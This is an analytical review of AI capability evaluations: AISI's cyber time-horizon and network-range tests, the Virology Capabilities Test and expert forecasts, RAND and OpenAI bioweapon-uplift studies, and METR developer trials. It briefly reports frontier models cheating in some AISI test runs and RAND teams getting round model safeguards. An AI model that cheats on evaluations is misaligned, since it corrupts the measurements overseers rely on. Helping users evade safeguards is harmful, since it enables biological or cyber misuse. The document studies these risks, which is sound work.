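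### How the token budget and the longest tasks affect the figure

The limit of 2.5 million tokens shortens the horizon. AISI keeps the limit low partly to compare systems over time, and partly because recent systems succeed so often without it that a horizon is impossible to calculate.

A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the time a person takes on each task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. The number of tokens rises roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. An agent that fails a long task under a tight limit may have been able to solve it with more tokens.

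For the most capable systems, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer systems also make better use of a large budget than older ones, so the smaller budget understates some of the progress between them. Among systems released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Making a trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6), but this only illustrates the size of the effect, since the two trends cover different sets of systems.

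AISI explains that evaluators who cap an agent's token budget implicitly assume that a larger one would make little difference. Until recently this was mostly true, because agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens only added to the cost. For newer agents, a larger budget does make a difference. This was a surprise about the test itself, though nobody seems to have written the assumption down as a prediction.

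The tasks impose a different limit. The longest takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI can locate a system's horizon only if it sees where the success rate starts to fall. If the system hardly ever fails the longest tasks, AISI cannot tell whether it would also manage tasks of 15 hours or 50. The horizon estimates therefore have very large upper error bars.

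With only six long tasks, the estimate could be too high or too low, because the six may be unusually easy or hard for AI systems. A system that could solve 80% of all the eight-hour cyber tasks AISI might have chosen would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of being able to solve all of six picked at random. A perfect record on six tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system is more than 80% reliable at that length, and repeated attempts at the same six don't help much. AISI also has few measured human times for these tasks.

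Systems with near-perfect records on eight-hour tasks can have a horizon of about 2 hours because AISI fits its curve to all the tasks, so failures on short but difficult ones reduce the estimate. Some of the hardest tasks for AI systems evidently aren't the ones that take people longest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports average success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

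Cheating could inflate the scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 breaking the rules in 11.4% of test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

AISI does not seem to have updated the doubling time since; none of the posts it listed between July and November 2026 has a title announcing a new one. In July, it compared open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. One of them, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed systems from four months earlier. In 2025, open-weight systems had been 6 to 10 months behind. But because GLM-5.2 trails the leading systems, its results cannot show whether those systems are still ahead of the trend. The more informative results since May come from simulated networks.

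### Simulated network attacks

By May 2026, AISI had two cyber ranges, both small simulated networks without active defenders. Agents started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range called "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts. Mythos Preview also completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No system had completed it before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April. Anthropic had given AISI a newer version, so the best results improved without the release of a new system.

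A smaller token budget could have reversed these results. AISI found that no system completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had used the budget from its short tasks, it would have recorded no completions, and readers might have concluded that the systems could not complete the test.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, consulting the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planned route to the target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI predicted that no system released in 2026 would solve it.

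AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to the end, after an infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out, at the 95% level, a true success rate below about 78%.

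AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (2026), from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that cyber capabilities had advanced faster during 2026 than AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them. By then AISI was evidently forecasting as well as fitting curves to past results.

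Zero Energy was easier than its designers had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a set-up error that let the AI systems reach protected parts of the network without first breaking in from outside. The range also had no security team, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. AISI had also disabled the AI systems' safeguards against misuse. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

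The set-up error makes the results weaker evidence against AISI's prediction, which was presumably about the range it meant to build. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error alone cannot explain why the two newer systems always succeeded. The newer systems might still have failed from the intended starting point. AISI plans to test future systems from both inside and outside the network.

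News reports made AISI's prediction public at the same time as the result and gave no date or probability for the prediction, so they are limited evidence that the result surprised AISI. But AISI's conduct fits the prediction. It spent five months on a range that was supposed to stay difficult, which would have been a poor use of time if it had expected a system released the same year to succeed on every completed attempt.

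Of the three cases, Zero Energy most directly challenges the false-objectivity charge, because the test's designers made the prediction that failed. AISI chose the network, the defences and the goal, and was trying to build a test that current systems could not solve. It had predicted the less alarming result, though a critic might suspect a security institute of wanting alarming ones.

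## Virology troubleshooting, matched years before experts expected

The median forecast for Cybench was too low by 20 percentage points, or about nine months of progress, but a forecast about virology was wrong by more than five years. In a survey that ended in February 2025, the median respondent predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. A comparison in April 2025 showed that it already had. The respondents had not designed the test, though, so their error is less direct evidence against the false-objectivity charge than AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy.

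### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to do about it. Researchers mainly from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published it in April 2025. Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* describes a typical question, in which a researcher has been growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell and wants to know the most likely cause of a problem. Many questions include an image.

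The VCT's designers wanted to test knowledge that virologists pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), co-written by the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test. Many questions came from obscure problems in their own experiments. Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* calls the questions "Google-proof". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this, reporting that novices who could search the internet but not use AI scored only 5.1% on VCT questions.

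Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a person or AI system gets credit only for selecting all the true statements and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 (0.5⁴) and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. The designers chose a format that AI systems found harder than ordinary multiple choice or composing an answer, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

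For the human baseline, virologists answered questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI language models and colleagues.

### What the experts and AI systems scored

The experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. All but one of the leading AI systems beat the experts' average. Each expert answered a different selection of questions, so the designers also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's selection, and o3 outscored 94% of them.

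Older systems had also done well. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than about 75% and o1 better than about 89%. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) likewise describes GPT-4o as matching the median virologist. Chow reports that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% and the October 2024 version 33.6%. An AI system that anyone could use was therefore ahead of the average expert about ten months before the designers published the test.

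All-or-nothing scoring explains much of why the experts averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field. If an expert judged each statement correctly 75% of the time, and the errors were independent, they would get all five statements in a question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). The time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues probably lowered the experts' scores too, since a virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more than half an hour and could ask a colleague. The result shows that AI systems beat experts who worked alone and quickly, but it doesn't establish that the systems know more virology.

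Some of the official answers may also be debatable, so virologists may sometimes have lost marks for defensible answers. Ho and Berg observe that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. But debatable official answers would lower AI systems' scores too, unless the systems' answers happened to match the question writers' opinions, so this probably doesn't explain why o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

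### Where the test stands now

AI scores have continued to rise. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks results on the test, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, about four points above o3.

The designers released a second version in July 2026, with 279 questions. The AI company Reflection tested 13 open-weight systems on the 107 questions without images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored highest with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Reflection's own system, Beam, tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Unlike the experts in the original baseline, the AI systems could not look anything up because they had no tools.

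These percentages aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because the questions differ and the new results leave out images. But they show that systems without a company controlling access now score more than twice as high as experts on the written questions.

AI scores on the test have not yet reached their ceiling. Anthropic called the test saturated in 2025 because AI systems had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The best score when they wrote was 43.8%, which could be the ceiling only if more than half of the questions were faulty. They consider this implausible given how carefully the designers reviewed the questions.

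### AISI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained a similar result with its own open-ended questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments. It used AI systems to grade the answers. Its human experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. Most were presumably scientists with PhDs, but AISI also accepted some professionals with equivalent experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, who may have known less about laboratory work.

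An AI system first outscored the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025, every leading system AISI tested could do so, and the best scored nearly 90% higher than the experts' baseline of 44%, which works out to about 83%.

AI systems took about a year longer to reach expert level on questions with images. AISI based these questions on problems a novice would have when following a laboratory protocol, such as identifying colonies in a petri dish or dealing with contamination. AI systems first outperformed experts on these tasks, where the experts scored from 42% to 64%, in mid-2025. Until then, they had given much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could.

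AI systems had outscored individual experts on both the VCT and AISI's written questions by about mid-2024. The two organisations used different questions, experts and scoring rules, so the result is unlikely to be due to one team's design choices. However, both exist partly to study dangers from AI, and a critic could argue that both tend to write tests that make AI look capable.

AISI's results don't contradict any expectation it is known to have recorded, and it doesn't report having predicted when AI systems would surpass its experts. Its description of the image-question results suggests that the change was recent and fast, but AISI doesn't say that anyone there had thought such a change unlikely.

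### The forecast and the team comparison

The forecast comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) describe the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. TIME later reported that it took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers from think tanks working on biosecurity, and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They were well qualified to judge how hard virology is, and those who had attended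 the workshops presumably also knew something about AI.

Respondents estimated when AI would reach the capabilities described in 13 scenarios. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

When respondents made these forecasts, no teams of virologists had taken the VCT, so nobody knew what score AI would need to match a top team. Williams and colleagues ran the team comparison afterwards because the median expert in the survey believed that AI this capable would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely. Working with SecureBio, they tested five teams of virologists, compared the best team's performance with that of AI as of April 2025, and found that o3 could match it.

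A team comparison is a harder test for AI than the original baseline, because virologists with different specialities can pool their knowledge, whereas the individual experts had to work without colleagues. Using the best of several teams raises the standard further, by an amount that depends on luck and on how many teams took part. If team scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical team, and the best of ten about 1.5.

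*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, is slightly ambiguous about what AI had to do. The text uses "match" to describe how o3 compares with top virologists, but a chart caption refers to AI that will "outperform" the best team, which a tie would not satisfy. Even if AI had needed a few more months to pull ahead, a forecast of after 2030 would have been far too late.

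A median date does not show how unlikely respondents considered a result as early as April 2025, but it allows a rough estimate. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 gave AI a 50% chance of matching the team within six years, with the same chance each month until it did. The forecaster would have given about a 3% chance (1 − 0.5^(0.25/6)) of a match within three months, which is below the 5% cut-off for a contradiction. A forecaster who expected AI to improve gradually towards the standard would have given less than 3%, while one who suspected that AI had already reached it would have given more.

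### Whose expectation failed

Experts and superforecasters both predicted dates that were much too late, but they didn't choose the questions or the scoring. The result would directly refute the false-objectivity charge only if the test's designers had expected AI to do badly.

Their public statements are too vague to establish that. Donoughe told Chow that it had "been unclear whether the models are also able to offer detailed practical assistance". Hendrycks said that earlier systems had a lot of theoretical knowledge but not practical knowledge. Both remarks suggest that the outcome was in doubt, but neither includes a number, and both men made them after seeing the results. AI Frontiers calls the results "striking" in one place and says in another that they "should not be surprising", because AI had been improving in every scientific subject. The second statement may be a fair inference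 from the trend, but hindsight bias could also explain it.

By the time of the survey, the designers had evidence that the forecasters lacked. TIME reports that the forecasters did not know Donoughe was already testing AI systems for the capability they were asked about. The designers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, and xAI acknowledged the work in a February 2025 document.

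Donoughe also co-authored the survey study, so a sceptic might suspect that the researchers picked a milestone they knew AI was close to reaching, to make the forecasts look bad. Nothing in the published accounts supports this, and even if it were true, respondents could still have answered that AI was close. The choice of milestone could make a surprise more likely to come to light, but it couldn't make experts believe the milestone was years away.

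The VCT's designers include SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce risks from AI, so a result that makes AI look dangerous may have fitted what both groups already believed. In this respect the VCT is weaker evidence than Zero Energy, where AISI had predicted the less alarming result.

The episode is better evidence against a broader form of the charge, that test results only reflect what experts in the subject already think. Virologists wrote the questions, took the test and set the standard, yet people with similar training badly misjudged how AI would compare. After April 2025, a biologist could no longer reasonably claim that AI was years from matching a top team on these questions.

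Biologists could still disagree about what the result meant. Ho and Berg regard the VCT as more informative about real risk than other public biology tests, but they consider a high score on any such test ambiguous, partly because written questions cannot test manual skill. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's own Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call the relation between test scores and real-world risk "an open question". Forecasters later made the opposite error, overestimating how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory.

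### AI progress or the difficulty of the test

TIME attributes the mistaken forecast to a poor understanding of how fast AI was progressing. That is possible, but respondents could also have misjudged how well AI was already doing or how well a team of virologists would do.

Any of these errors could lead someone to forecast a date after 2030. Suppose a respondent thinks that AI scores 10%, gains five points a year and needs 40% to match the best team (all three figures are invented). They would expect AI to match the team in six years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 33.6% by October 2024, and starting from that score would shorten the wait to about 15 months. But if the respondent also thought the best team would score 65%, the wait would be slightly over six years.

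Respondents probably underestimated the pace. The best dated scores rose by about ten points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October version and o3, and few people who expected that rate to continue would have predicted a wait of more than five years. But AI was well ahead of the average expert before the survey began, so respondents may also have had an outdated idea of what it could do. The designers had not yet published any VCT scores that could have corrected this.

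The experts may have had good reason to doubt AI's practical knowledge. The older evidence came largely from questions about theory, on which AI did very well. AI Frontiers reports that o1 scored about 87% on a test of the concepts behind weapons of mass destruction, against 60% for human experts. A biologist could accept such results and still believe that AI lacked the experience to rescue a failed experiment, which Hendrycks says was true of earlier systems.

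Part of the surprise may also have come from respondents overestimating the virologists. The experts' average of 22.1% was not yet public, and someone who expected a strong team to get most of the questions right would have thought AI needed a much higher score to match one than it actually did. A survey could separate the three errors by asking for a date along with AI's current score, its score a year later and the best team's score.

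## Earlier uplift studies that found less than was feared or hoped

AI did better on the virology test than experts expected, but some experiments that measured what people achieve with an AI system found less benefit than was feared or hoped. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published a study that found no statistically significant help with planning or researching a biological attack. In 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. Only METR asked people to predict the result beforehand, so its trial is much better evidence about the false-objectivity charge than the other two studies.

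### RAND's attack-planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. LLM A and LLM B were RAND's labels for two AI systems it did not name. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

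Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then gave final scores. RAND combined biological feasibility B and operational feasibility O into a viability score, V = √(B × O). This geometric mean penalises uneven scores. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The best of the 12 plans scored 5.11, well below the 7 needed for RAND's "satisfactory" band.

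Some possible reasons for RAND's result appear in the chat logs. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers and spent time getting round its safeguards. Because RAND tested both systems with their safeguards in place, the result is weak evidence of how much either could have helped if it had answered every question.

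Differences between the teams also mattered more than access to AI. RAND added three teams with AI access to one scenario. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or AI, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Only four experts scored that plan, and it did not go through the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credit the team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of academic papers. With only four internet-only teams in the comparison, one unusually weak or strong team could hide an effect of AI or create the appearance of one.

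RAND concluded from this that AI systems of the time could not help plan a biological attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes an even broader version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor, and objects that the exercise tested only planning. Mouton and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in their report, acknowledging that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers and that the design may have prevented anyone from developing a viable plan. Either problem could have produced a null result even if the AI systems were dangerous.

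### OpenAI's study with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams, and many more of them. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

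The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Participants had five hours to complete all five. Experts graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on scales of 1 to 10, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. OpenAI found no improvement in innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

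The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, so the biologists' larger gain doesn't show that AI helps experts more than beginners. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. OpenAI also warns that the gain in completeness may partly reflect GPT-4's long answers, since people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

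The accuracy scores could also miss some real help. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, because in practice those steps would then have failed too. Walsh points out that someone who got almost everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

### The dispute over the statistical correction

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 possible comparisons, so chance would produce two or three false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, which for 50 comparisons would lower it from 5% to 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been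 statistically significant if it had assessed only that measure and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring conclusion. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate, and a single test of total accuracy would have answered it. He thought OpenAI had probably made the mistake through inexperience.

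Marcus offered two further arguments, both weaker. The share of biologists who scored at least 8 out of 10 was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he compared to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But each biologist did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. That makes the result less surprising than five tails. He also noted that on one task, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8, against one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

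Marcus's main argument is better, because a researcher who names one question in advance doesn't need to correct for 50 comparisons. But OpenAI doesn't report having named total accuracy in advance as its main measure. If someone picks that measure because it gave the strongest result, the correction is justified. A dated analysis plan would have shown whether the correction was needed, and Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test.

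OpenAI had partly answered Marcus's criticism in its report, warning that standard significance tests guard against false alarms rather than missed dangers, which is again the problem of inductive risk. It also interpreted the results as a sign that the unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, although they were not statistically significant. OpenAI and Marcus therefore disagreed more about how to present the data than about the data themselves.

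The correction affected whether OpenAI could call the gain in accuracy statistically significant, but not the size of the gain. Neither side could say whether 0.88 points on a ten-point scale would matter in practice, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. Two readers drew different conclusions from the same scores, one reassuring and one alarming, which supports the part of the false-objectivity charge that concerns interpretation.

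### What the fears of 2023 predicted

Neither RAND nor OpenAI published a prediction of its result. In a preliminary report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) had found that AI could produce concerning text, but left its practical effect to future research. Like Hong and colleagues, OpenAI used statistical tests that could detect only a benefit from AI, but it did not say it expected one.

OpenAI says its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material they found online and how easily participants found detailed protocols. If the internet alone was already that useful, there was less for GPT-4 to add. But these are recollections from after the study, and they are about the internet rather than the uplift from GPT-4.

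The fear that AI would help attackers came from public debate. RAND's October 2023 newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* warned that AI might help attackers succeed where earlier attacks had failed for lack of knowledge. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) recalls two other warnings. Scientists at Harvard and MIT had suggested that "capable future" chatbots could help malicious people cause pandemics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that existing AI tools could fill in some steps of bioweapons production that people could not find on Google or in textbooks.

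None of these warnings implied a particular score. The Harvard and MIT scientists were writing about future systems, so no result from 2023 could contradict them. Amodei's claim was about existing tools, so it is easier to test. But it is compatible with a small average gain, because a tool can fill in some steps and still leave most of the task undone. RAND's researchers saw no AI output that gave their teams a meaningful advantage, which fits poorly with his claim, but the two organizations may have tested different systems on different steps, and RAND's teams often had requests refused.

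The null results matched the views of other participants in the debate, who had expected little from AI. Anders cites a Georgetown University study from December 2023, according to which biological attacks were possible without AI even for non-experts. Mouton and colleagues cite an essay in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

The two studies therefore don't count as contradictions, and they do little to rebut the false-objectivity charge. A critic could use OpenAI's study to support it. Anders reports that the technology site Gizmodo suspected OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, of wanting to ease concerns about its products, and the study's headline finding did ease them.

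### METR's trial of software developers

METR's trial concerned software, but it is relevant because much of AI research is programming, and AI companies treat AI's ability to speed up that research as a dangerous capability. If AI systems greatly accelerate the work of building their successors, AI capabilities could grow faster than developers and governments can respond.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Each developer worked under both conditions, which removed much of the problem RAND had with uneven teams. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in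 AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The study measured how long each task took.

METR collected forecasts from the developers themselves and from experts in economics and machine learning.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
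| Developers' estimate after the tasks | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the result ran from 2% to 39% longer. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios of times, this implies a standard error of about 0.08, so a true saving of 24% would be more than five standard errors from what METR measured. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between forecast and result. The average forecasts don't show how confident each forecaster was, so the exact degree of surprise is unknown, but all three groups were wrong about the direction and size of the effect.

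The designers were surprised too. *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, had written down beforehand that he expected AI to make the developers twice as fast, which would have halved their completion times. He thought this fairly obvious. The trial contradicted him, even though he had helped choose the tasks, the comparison and the measure. If the design had merely reproduced its authors' opinions, it should have found a large time saving.

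After the trial, the 16 developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. They had done tasks both with and without it, but the experience had hardly changed their opinion. If METR had only surveyed them and not recorded their times, it would have found a benefit and had no reason to doubt it.

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for several. The developers knew their code extremely well, so AI could help them less, and the projects were large and had many unwritten standards. The AI systems were also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Lack of practice with the tools may also have contributed. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, and the only one with more than 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI, though one person is weak evidence.

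### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reported the preliminary results in February 2026. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result was statistically significant.

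METR warned that both estimates probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while they did other work, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

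METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The later estimate for the returning developers is close to the 24% saving that participants had predicted for early 2025, so their forecast may have been less than a year too early. The first trial still contradicts that forecast, which was about the tools of early 2025.

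The follow-up also shows that a surprising result can go out of date while people continue to cite it. METR measured the 19% slowdown with particular AI tools, and by the time it tried to repeat the study, developers relied on AI so heavily that it was hard to find a fair comparison group.

### What the results could rule out

RAND's result is compatible with a modest benefit from AI. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in viability of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. An improvement of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, still in the "problematic" band. The exercise is therefore fairly good evidence that the two systems, with their safeguards on, did not help teams like these turn poor plans into workable ones. It can't exclude a smaller gain, or a large one for a rare team that knew how to use the systems well. Mouton and colleagues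 estimated that they could have detected only a change of about one point.

OpenAI described its study as able to detect only very large effects. If its footnote about total accuracy refers to the biologists' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error was at most about 0.5 and the upper end of a 95% interval would be just under 2 points, so a larger average gain in written accuracy was unlikely. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-4 helped the biologists, and its uncorrected test of total accuracy found that GPT-4 did. For the students, OpenAI could not separate how useful GPT-4 was from the effect of its refusals. Neither RAND nor OpenAI tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory.

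Both results also apply only to AI systems from 2023. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), judged that newer systems could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk level.

The confidence interval in METR's first trial excluded any average time saving for those developers, tasks and tools, so the result was not null. The trial could not rule out savings for people working on unfamiliar code, or for AI researchers, who often write short experimental programs rather than maintain a large, mature project. The follow-up's results were null. Taken at face value, the new recruits' figures would rule out an average saving of more than 15%, but developers withheld some tasks, which makes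 even that limit unreliable.

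## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site's trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. RAND and OpenAI had tested what people could write about a biological attack, and neither published a prediction of its result. Active Site's designers wrote down beforehand how many people they thought would succeed, and assumed that those with AI systems would do so more than twice as often as those with only the internet. Very few people in either group succeeded, and slightly fewer did so with AI.

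### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. They were probably more able than the general public, since those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, where the norm is 100.

All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI systems. The AI group could choose among the leading systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August. These systems ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals are less likely to explain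 the result than they were in RAND's exercise.

The trial had three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells and keep them alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions or teaching. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work. The main result was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. It did not include a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids or a final task in measuring RNA.

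The designers had few opportunities to steer the outcome once the trial began. They had registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. After the trial, but before they knew which participants had used AI, the designers made one change. They lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure. This made success easier, so it cannot explain why the success rates were so low.

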